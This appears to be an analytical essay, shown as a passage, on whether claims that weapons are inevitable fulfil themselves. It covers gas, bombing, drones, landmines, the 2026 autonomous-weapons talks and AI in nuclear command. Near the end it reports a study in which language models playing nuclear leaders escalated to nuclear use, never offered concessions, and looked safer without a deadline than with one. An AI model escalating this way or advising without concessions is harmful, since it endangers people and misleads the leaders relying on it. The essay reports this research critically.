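| **Bombing of cities** | The air force mainly supported armies; ignored the first British raids | Central to the air force; answered an accidental raid by bombing Berlin |
| **Poison gas** | Slowed the army's fast attacks; kept the limit | Army and air force both disliked it; kept the limit |

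By his count, culture predicted the result in all seven episodes, the usual theory of organisations in three, and each of the others in two. The count somewhat favours his theory, since he decided what each theory predicted after the events. But the beliefs he relies on appear in training, doctrine and spending from before the war. British officers resented the civilian chemists who had arrived with gas warfare in the previous war, and the RAF did not want gas to take space from explosives in its aircraft. German commanders found that gas got in the way of rapid movement.

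The obvious rival explanation for restraint with gas is deterrence: each side held back because the other could retaliate. The British papers contain plenty of evidence for this. In 1942 the army chose to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, partly because it feared gas attacks on India. When Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on Soviet troops, the chiefs of staff were alarmed that he might have to keep his word. Legro replies that they still refused to accept the evidence about Japan in 1944, when India was no longer in danger. He could add that Germany's ability to retaliate against bombing did not stop Churchill from ordering it.

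But Legro's comparison leaves out the countries that did use gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia and Japan in China, against enemies that had little or no means of retaliating. That pattern fits deterrence very well. Fear of retaliation probably explains why neither Britain nor Germany started a gas war on purpose, and the officers' dislike of gas explains why accidents such as Bari did not start one.

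The American submarine order also fits poorly with Legro's argument. He notes that between the wars the US Navy, like the British, neglected the submarine despite its potential against Japan. By his argument, a service with that culture should have kept to the rules, at least for a while. According to Holwitt's evidence, the Navy changed its mind within about a year, once war looked close and the gains were clear. Military culture can delay a decision to break a limit, but a large enough advantage may overcome that culture before anyone outside the service notices.

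### Armed drones

The United States opposed targeted killing before becoming its best-known practitioner. From late 2000 Israel used mostly helicopter-fired missiles to kill Palestinians it accused of organising attacks. In July 2001 Martin Indyk, the American ambassador to Israel, said on Israeli television, "They are extrajudicial killings, and we do not support that." American presidents had forbidden assassination since 1976.

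The Air Force had already fired a missile from a Predator, a surveillance drone, in a test that February. Officials then argued about who should use the armed version. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, questioned whether someone in his job should operate such a weapon, and later told the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, "This was new ground." Days after the attacks, President George W. Bush gave the CIA wide authority to kill members of al-Qaeda. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan in October 2001, and in November 2002 one killed six people in a car in Yemen, far from any battlefield. The United States carried out about 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018.

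I know of nobody who said in the summer of 2001 that the United States was bound to do this, and Indyk had said roughly the opposite.

A terrorist attack changed the policy, and armed drones were ready by then. They could watch a target for hours without risking a pilot, and government lawyers held that killing an enemy in an armed conflict was not assassination.

Claims that armed drones would spread regardless came later and concerned exports. For years the United States sold them to hardly anyone except Britain, partly because of a 1987 arrangement among suppliers to limit the spread of missiles. China sold its own to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others. Turkey, which could not get armed American drones, built the Bayraktar TB2, and its maker has since exported it to more than 30 countries. In July 2020 the Trump administration loosened its reading of the arrangement,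 partly on the ground that American refusals only sent buyers to China. By then armed drones were spreading without American sales, and the new policy added another seller.

More than 40 states probably now have armed drones, and the number would be much higher if it included small commercial drones that drop grenades. American practice may have made the weapon more respectable. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, acknowledged in 2012 that the United States was "establishing precedents that other nations may follow". But most buyers had wars or rebellions of their own, and Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020, in which the TB2 did a great deal of damage, did more to promote armed drones than any legal precedent. If Washington had kept to Indyk's position, Israel would almost certainly have continued its targeted killings and Turkey would still have wanted drones,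 but fewer governments might have used them outside their own wars.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

A limit can also give way after decades of success. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and more than 160 states joined it, though Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

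Their governments argued that Russia had become more dangerous since it invaded Ukraine, where it had laid mines on a huge scale, and that they should not deny themselves a weapon their likely attacker was using. None argued that landmines were bound to come back. Russia had never joined the treaty, so they had always known that it had mines. But they now thought an invasion was more likely, which raised the expected harm of being without mines, so S in the assurance game had fallen. Their belief about Russia was based on what it had already done, so it was not a self-fulfilling prophecy, although Russian planners may now cite the withdrawals in turn.

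A withdrawal from the treaty takes effect after six months or, if the departing state is at war by then, when the war ends. Ukraine, which had joined in 2005, was at war and so could not leave when it most wanted to. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had since destroyed about a million mines, so it would have to make or buy new ones.

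## Why some weapons were limited and others were not

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin predicted that governments would break their promises about gas and bombing. They did bomb cities, but Britain and Germany never used gas against each other in battle. Since Baldwin made the same forecast about both weapons, something besides the forecast must explain the different outcomes. The table compares these two weapons with nine other cases.

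| Weapon | Did anyone call adoption inevitable? | Effect on behaviour | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bombing of cities** | Yes, Baldwin did, and air force leaders thought so before him | Britain built bombers and trained crews to attack cities, but also looked for a defence | Limits collapsed in 1940 | A long war would probably have ended them anyway |
| **Poison gas** | Yes, Baldwin and many soldiers did | Governments prepared masks and stocks of gas | Britain and Germany did not use it against each other in battle | Each side feared retaliation, and officers disliked gas |
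| **Blinding lasers** | Some American officers came close | Warnings that lasers would spread helped to bring about a ban | No army seems to have fielded them | Armies did not want them much |
| **Soviet germ weapons** | In effect, since the KGB said the Americans were already building them | Probably made the Soviet programme larger | A huge secret programme, while the Americans did not resume theirs | Soviet officers and biologists wanted the technology and the money |
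| **Hydrogen bomb** | In effect, since Truman's advisers said the Soviets could build it | Truman concluded that he had no choice | Both sides built it | The Soviet programme had already begun |
| **Armed drones** | Only later, about exports | The United States loosened its export rules | Probably more than 40 states have them | Buyers had wars of their own and other sellers |
| **American germ weapons** | No, the best-known warnings were conditional | Gave officials one more reason to stop | Nixon renounced them in 1969 | The United States had nuclear weapons |
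| **Spread of nuclear weapons** | No, Kennedy's warning was conditional | May have helped to produce treaties | Nine states have them | Kennedy's numbers were too high |
| **Neutron bomb** | No, though Deng wanted China to match whatever others had done | China developed and tested one | Nobody deployed it in Europe, and China seems never to have deployed its own | Other weapons could do the same job |
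| **Submarine attacks on merchant ships** | No | None | The rules collapsed in 1939 and 1941 | Attackers gained whatever the enemy did |
| **Landmines** | No | None | Five states left the treaty in 2025 and 2026 | Russia had become more dangerous |

Bombing is the only case in which a claim of inevitability helped to fulfil itself, and even there it was probably a minor cause. In three cases the predicted outcome did not happen: Britain and Germany did not fight a gas war, armies did not adopt blinding lasers, and the United States did not go back to making germ weapons, contrary to what the KGB told Soviet scientists. The other seven cases don't show whether such claims fulfil themselves. The hydrogen bomb and armed drones would probably have spread without any forecast, and in the remaining five nobody said beforehand that adoption was certain, so there is no claim to test.

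A claim can also do harm without coming true, as the Soviet germ weapons show. But limits often break down when nobody has called their collapse inevitable, as the submarine rules and the landmine treaty did.

### What makes a limit hold

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) looked for conditions that separate the limits on weapons that lasted from those that did not. They count a limit as successful if it restrains what states do, even if a few cheat. They group the conditions by how much states want a limit and how easily they could keep one.

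How much states want to limit a weapon depends on its military value and how horrible it is. A weapon can be horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills indiscriminately or threatens political stability. Military value matters most, because governments put their own security first. A church council condemned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but within a few decades they were in widespread use. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but states that have them keep them because nothing else is as powerful. Gas has some military value, since it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but most states have decided that this isn't worth the suffering and the risk that the enemy will use gas in return.

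A limit is easier to keep when it draws a clear line. "No gas" is easy to understand, but the rules on bombing allowed some targets and not others, and in wartime states widened the list of permitted targets. States must also be able to obey the limit without crippling themselves. A submarine that had to surface before attacking could not do this. States also need some way to see whether others are obeying. Finally, a limit is easier to keep if few states have to agree to it, provided they include the ones with the weapon.

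Many limits last because states fear retaliation. No outside authority can force a state to keep its word, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out, so states generally rely on reciprocity. Scharre and Lamberth think a limit's legal status has almost no effect on whether it lasts. States have broken treaties in wartime but kept to informal arrangements for decades.

### Where the conditions do not fit

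These conditions explain Baldwin's mixed record fairly well, since bombers were far more useful to Britain in 1940 than gas was. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on military aircraft might have lasted longer than rules about targets, but the governments that met in Geneva in 1932 could not agree on such a ban.

Verifiability is the explanation that fits worst. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major agreements outside nuclear arms control have required verification since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth answer that states don't need inspectors if they can see violations for themselves. That works for lasers, because an army would notice its soldiers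 going blind, but it didn't work for the Soviet germ weapons, which stayed hidden for years. They still class the ban on germ weapons as a success with some violators, which is generous given how extensively the Soviet Union, one of its main negotiators, broke it. The ban on using germ weapons has held much better than the ban on producing them.

The number of parties doesn't explain well why some limits held and others failed, either. Only a handful of navies had to follow the submarine rules, and the rules still collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth write that states held back at first, then abandoned the rules when they found them impractical in wartime. That is roughly true of Britain, but not of Germany or the United States.

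Two of their examples of successful limits look weaker now. They cite the neutron bomb as a weapon that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly agreed not to pursue, but both countries developed it and only avoided deploying it in Europe. They also count the landmine ban among the complete bans that have largely worked, but five countries have left the treaty since that was written. They do warn that any limit can break down over time.

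Scharre and Lamberth drew their conditions from much the same history that this table covers, so a good fit between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. A stricter test would use only what officers said about a weapon's value before anyone proposed limiting it.

### Weapons that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, thinks that people underestimate how often states hold back from building weapons. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people remember dangerous weapons and broken treaties, while weapons that nobody built end up in footnotes or leave no public record. When people do come across an abandoned weapon, they tend to conclude that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

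By one count, governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust", which would have scattered radioactive material to contaminate people and ground. Edward Teller, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb, later proposed a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Treaties ended the attempts to control the weather that the United States began during the Vietnam War.

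One objection is that many of these weapons were too expensive or didn't work. Radioactive dust decays in storage, and the reactors that made it could have made plutonium for atomic bombs instead. A 10-gigaton bomb would have been far more powerful than needed to destroy a city. Abandoning such weapons is little evidence that a state would give up a useful one. Maas partly agrees. He says officials sometimes thought a technology unworkable or redundant, rightly or wrongly, and that infighting or diplomatic haggling decided other cases. He says concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was the real reason in only a few cases.

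The objection is weakest against the nuclear programmes, because atomic bombs certainly work. South Africa built six and dismantled them. But "undertaken or considered" covers a wide range of commitment, and several of the states that stopped had American protection. Maas also says that many people at the time thought the abandoned technologies were inevitable. If so, the table is missing many failed claims of inevitability. But he doesn't quote any of those people, so we can't add their claims to the count.

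A fair sample would have to start from a list of weapons drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, such as all the projects in several countries' research budgets for a given year. For each weapon, researchers would record whether people called it inevitable at the time, what tests showed about its value, whether anyone tried to limit it, and what became of it. They would have to treat countries that copied one another as a single case. They would also have to compare weapons that looked equally promising, because people are more likely to call a weapon inevitable if it already works well.

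Such a study would need far more than eleven cases. If armies adopted 30% of the weapons that nobody calls inevitable and 60% of equally promising weapons that people do call inevitable, researchers would need about 40 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. The eleven cases in the table are mostly famous weapons or treaties, so we can't use the one success and three failures to estimate how often inevitability claims are self-fulfilling.

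### How AI scores

The conditions apply to particular uses of AI and make little sense for AI in general. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity, as Latiff did in Chicago, but draw a different conclusion. Agreeing on "no AI" today would be like agreeing on "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Yet governments of that period did limit some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, while continuing to industrialize.

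The next table compares two uses of AI with blinding lasers, a case in which a ban has held.

| Condition | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Software that proposes targets for a person to approve | Weapons that attack without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value** | Low, since other weapons did the job | High | Probably high, especially where jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot |
| **Horror** | High | Low, since victims can't tell that software was involved | High, since many people object to a machine deciding to kill |
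| **Clear line** | Fairly clear | Unclear, since sorting images shades into choosing targets | Fairly clear on paper |
| **Ability to obey** | Easy | Hard once staff depend on the software | Hard for an army whose radio links keep failing |
| **Ability to check others** | Good enough, since blinded soldiers would be evidence | Very poor | Poor, since two drones can look alike and differ only in software |
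| **States that must agree** | Few makers | Many | Many |

Targeting software does badly on every condition. Weapons that attack without human approval do better on two of them, because they provoke more horror and a ban on them could draw a clearer line. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. But an army could stay within a ban based on that description by having a person approve each attack, even hurriedly.

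The hardest part of limiting military AI is checking that states comply. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same, only one of which a 1987 treaty banned, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No such measurement can show what an AI system will do. Scharre and Lamberth add that a state could change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors had left. They propose limits on things that outsiders can see, such as a ban on all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Such a ban would have been easier to agree on in 2022, before Russia and Ukraine began using these drones in enormous numbers.

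Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint in general, but he doubts that the prospects for restraining AI are good. States have tended to give up technologies that needed years of work before they earned any money, that one institution controlled, or that the public disliked. AI makes money at every stage, and many companies develop it. Public dislike is the most promising of the three, although the American polls suggest that it weakens if other countries go first. AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons might score better than either use in the table, if only because nine states would have to agree instead of dozens.

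Inevitability claims can also influence the conditions for limiting a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth warn that the perception of AI as a "game-changing" technology could make governments less willing to limit it, even if the perception is wrong. They expect such beliefs to become more accurate as armies use the systems, but by then the systems may be so much a part of the armed forces that giving them up is much harder. An exaggerated belief in AI's value would therefore do the most damage early on, when armies would lose least from a ban. A claim about military AI could plausibly fulfil itself in this way without changing anyone's opinion of what a rival will do.

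### Geneva, November 2026

Governments tested these conditions on autonomous weapons in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. They had banned blinding lasers under this treaty in 1995. It has 128 members, and any one of them can block a decision.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations on a binding protocol, with a draft ready in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 2028 instead (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028*). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one (JURIST, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*).

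The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons. It also objected to the procedure and blocked the agenda.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text grew weaker over the week. The account is partisan, because Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put the main parts of the proposal in brackets, which mark disputed words. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though not necessarily a binding one. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

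The experts now have until 2028 to write an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. This goes a little further than their previous task, to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (CCW, 2025). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see it less favourably (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Red Cross, whose expert meetings had prepared the way for the laser ban, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

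If Scharre and Lamberth are right that legal status matters little, the campaigners may have lost less in the dispute over the word "negotiate" than in the one over "prohibitions and restrictions". A voluntary agreement could still state clearly what is forbidden, but a binding one without prohibitions would give states no definite rule to obey.

Neither the United States nor Russia seems to have based its case on inevitability. Both want more freedom to develop the weapons, according to ABC News. That is a simpler explanation of what happened, and it fits the condition of military value. The United States had dropped its opposition to the laser ban within months, partly because it had little to lose. In 2026 the support of 98 states was not enough, because the countries that objected wanted the weapons the others hoped to ban.

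Supporters of a treaty came closer to claiming that time was running out. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador. He was criticizing diplomats to hurry them, and similar warnings helped bring about the laser ban. Activists say drones that choose their own targets have already attacked in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, so they could still be limited before they become common.

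Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to make them outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s and got their treaty, but Russia, China and the United States did not join.

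## What AI could do in nuclear command, and the case for letting it

A ban on AI with launch authority would cover only one step in nuclear command. If missiles were heading for the United States, its forces would first have to detect the launch and judge whether it was real. Planners would supply options, advisers would explain them, and the president would decide. The order would then have to reach the crews who carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), a technical primer, notes that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. It predicts that the use of modern machine learning there "will only grow with time", which is much more likely to hold for some of these steps than for others.

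### Detecting a launch and judging whether it is real

American satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engines within about a minute of launch. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Software already does part of the detecting and tracking, and people interpret the results, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). Some of the warning sensors already use simple forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*.

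American officers look for confirmation from both satellites and radars before they treat an attack as real, a practice called dual phenomenology. The two kinds of sensor observe different physical effects, so they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and learned that a training exercise had got into the live system.

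On 26 September 1983, satellites reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had no other data to check the report against. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the warning.

Some invented numbers show why the second sensor matters. Suppose software examines 1,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly classes one in 10,000 as an attack. It will raise a false alarm about once in ten years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, only about 1% of the alarms will be real. Suppose a second, independent sensor confirms one false alarm in 1,000. If neither sensor would miss a real attack, an alarm that both support is about 91% likely to be real.

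AI could make each sensor more accurate. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the heat pattern of a suspected launch with those of past launches, and to spot readings that suggest a faulty sensor. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence.

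Combining the data might reveal things that analysts miss, but it could also weaken the independence that makes the second sensor valuable. If one program interprets both feeds, a single mistake can affect both. If the program confirmed one false alarm in 100 instead of one in 1,000, a confirmed alarm in the example would be only 50% likely to be real. Officers could guard against this by keeping a separate display for each kind of sensor. Even a perfect detector would show only that something had been launched. As Agahi points out, judging whether a launch is a threat takes knowledge of the political situation.

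### How many minutes a leader has

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. The president gets only part of this, because officers must assess the warning first and crews need time to launch afterwards. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

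Peter Singer, who writes on the technology of war, thinks that boost-glide weapons cut the whole window to less than ten minutes. These weapons separate from a rocket and glide at high speed, manoeuvring around defences. They fly lower than ballistic missiles, so radars detect them late. Satellites would still detect the rocket's launch, so the main loss is time for radar to confirm the attack. A president might have to choose between acting on satellite data alone and waiting until the weapon had almost arrived.

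### Planning options and advising the leader

Much of the planning happens long before a crisis, and the president would choose mainly from prepared options. In October 2024 General Cotton said that US Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools" for complex situations with little time, according to 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs*. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that he wanted a person in the loop because this would "maximize the adoption of these capabilities" and keep America's edge over its adversaries.

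His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, went further in August 2026. He said the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. Like Hegseth's claim that speed wins, this lowers the threshold for adoption by making it seem disastrous to hold back alone. Correll also said that AI's development should preserve human judgement, and he gave no sign of wanting AI to decide on a launch.

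Singer doubts that nuclear planners need much help from AI. Nuclear weapons are mainly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance, whereas AI has been most useful for finding small, moving ones. His point applies to cities and missile silos, but less to mobile launchers and submarines. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, fears in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI could find those too. He argues that a state that expected to lose its hidden weapons would have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

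Advice is the step where AI could most easily influence a launch without anyone deciding that it should. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, call direct contributions by existing AI to decisions on going to war "imminent and inevitable". They base this partly on the technology's spread and potential usefulness, and partly on states' belief that they must keep an advantage over their rivals. Only the last reason depends on what states think of one another.

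Erskine and Miller are not recommending such advice. They worry about automation bias, the excessive trust in machines that Bode also describes. They think language models make this worse because the text they produce reads as if it came from deliberation. Leaders may then treat a statistical prediction as a considered judgement and feel less responsible for what follows.

People do over-rely on machines in combat. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the crews' training had taught them to trust the software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in 2024 by asking 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from AI or from a person. Those who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it, those who knew a little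 trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Training might therefore reduce over-reliance, although no experiment can reproduce the stress of a nuclear alert.

A computer program can also reinforce its users' fears. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). The program's bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise. This came close to a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the alert could have alarmed the Americans in turn.

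Singer replies that no leader would blindly follow a machine on the most important decision of his life, since politicians are usually confident in their own judgement. He is probably right about a machine that openly recommends a launch. Shanahan is concerned about AI that a leader doesn't know about. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports on enemy troop movements, a second analyst might rely on the summary, and the president might hear only the conclusion.

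### Deciding, sending the order and carrying it out

American commanders have said repeatedly that AI will not make nuclear decisions. "We must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us," Cotton said in October 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. That August he had told reporters that American forces prohibited AI from authorising nuclear operations, even though China and Russia might not (The Washington Times, 2024). He rejected this use of AI regardless of what rivals might do, much as Nixon had rejected germ weapons.

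Once the president decides, a short coded message goes out to the forces, and crews check the codes before they act. Air Force and Space Force officials think AI could help the order arrive quickly and securely, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. It might find a working route after an attack had destroyed some of the links. The same officials insist that people must be in the loop "or at least on" it. Being on the loop is weaker, since someone who only supervises has to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

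Crews launch the missiles, which then guide themselves. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so this last step has been largely automatic for decades. Singer writes that boost-glide weapons go further, using AI-enabled guidance to adjust their course. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which would have to steer itself across an ocean. A person still chooses to launch the weapon in each of these cases.

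### The Soviet test of automatic retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, have argued since 2019 that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI. They fear that fast or stealthy weapons could kill its leaders and destroy its communications before anyone ordered retaliation. If an enemy expected such an attack to work, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

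Soviet leaders had the same fear in the early 1980s, when the United States was deploying missiles in West Germany that they thought could reach Moscow within minutes. In response, they built Perimeter, which Westerners often call Dead Hand. Officers would turn it on in a crisis. Its radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leadership, launch authority passed to a duty crew in a protected bunker. The crew could send up command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

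Soviet officials had also considered a fully automatic version with no crew, according to *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman. They rejected it, apparently because they thought it too dangerous to let computers start a nuclear war. One of Hoffman's main sources was Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter. Other retired officers have described the finished system as fully automatic, so the accounts conflict. If Yarynich was right, a government that badly feared a surprise attack still wanted a person to make the last decision. But the crew would have been in a bunker, cut off from everyone else, with orders that covered the situation exactly, so their main contribution would have been the chance to refuse those orders.

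Yarynich also gave the best argument for such a system. He told Wired in 2009 that Perimeter was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an unclear warning could turn it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Without it, he might have felt he had to launch at once or lose the chance. On this account, partly automating retaliation gave leaders more time to decide whether to launch.

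The United States found other ways to get the same assurance. Its submarines at sea are very hard to destroy in a first strike, and presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to officers in some circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz note. From 1967 to 1991 it also kept its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but people had to launch them. Americans learned about Perimeter in the early 1990s, and the United States has not copied it in the more than thirty years since, though a Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. This counts against the argument that states must match whatever a rival adopts, at least when they have another way to do the job.

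### Automation as a threat

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that a state might automate its nuclear launches to frighten others. They point out that nuclear threats against another nuclear state are hard to believe, because carrying one out would be suicidal. That wouldn't stop a computer from launching unless someone programmed it to. A leader could therefore make a threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

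Three experiments in Britain tested this. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. All participants first read a vague warning. Some then read that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon and would make the final decision himself. Others read that an AI system would carry out the launch automatically.

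In an experiment with 800 members of the public, those who read about the AI system rated the likelihood of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. About 20% of the AI group strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 11% of the other group. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

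The third experiment involved 117 members of parliament, who are much closer to the people such a threat would target. They put the chance of Russia carrying out the threat at about 39% with automation and 38.5% without, no real difference. Yet they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation made them less certain of their own estimates, or gave them a better excuse for backing down. In their 2026 article, they write that automation made the threats more credible, without mentioning that the politicians did not find them more credible.

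The scenario also removes the main practical difficulty by telling respondents that British and American intelligence has confirmed the system is on. A real government could not easily prove this, and its enemies would suspect that someone could still turn it off. The Soviet Union never used Perimeter in this way because it kept the system secret.

Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch incredibly dangerous and do not recommend it. Their argument is also a poor basis for a race to automate launches. In a game of chicken, a driver who sees his rival throw out the steering wheel does best to swerve, so a forecast that Russia was certain to automate its launches would give NATO a reason not to do the same.

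### Language models in simulated crises

In February 2026 newspapers reported that AI models were far more willing than people to start a nuclear war. The reports were based on *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), for which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

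On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose at the same time, from options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the change.

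At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The 95% in the headlines is this share of games, not the share of decisions that led to a nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

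In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of those games. An official who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it much safer than it was.

Singer warns against reading too much into such studies. They have the model act as the leader, which no government proposes. Payne agrees that nobody suggests letting language models make nuclear decisions, and describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial. In some, a player was told that its opportunity might not come again, and the accidents could only make things worse. Since only models played, we also can't tell how far people would have escalated under the same rules.

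The study is more relevant to advice. A model that never suggests concessions would be a poor adviser, even to a leader free to ignore it, because a concession might be the option most likely to end the crisis. Payne did not test whether models leave concessions out of their advice, and a model asked for a balanced list of options might well include them. Singer's own worry is that AI will make people more likely to start a war, by feeding an arms race, encouraging miscalculation and shortening the time to decide.

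### How far adoption has gone

Public speeches make AI in nuclear command sound more urgent than it seems to be inside the Pentagon. In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in nuclear command offered both opportunities and risks, and urged nuclear states to commit to human control. Revisiting that article in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though work continues on some, such as protecting NC3 against cyberattack. They also see modest progress towards agreement on human control, because China publicly accepted the principle in November 2024.

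Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. This seems to conflict with the simple AI already in warning sensors and with Cotton's decision tools, unless he meant only modern AI in the launch process itself. He thought indirect use, through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, was "all but certain". There is less evidence from other countries. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions, though the most secret projects might not appear in public requests.

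| Step | AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Detecting a launch** | Simple forms in use in the United States, with newer ones in development |
| **Judging whether it is real** | In development, with people making the judgement |
| **Planning options** | US Strategic Command says it is developing tools |
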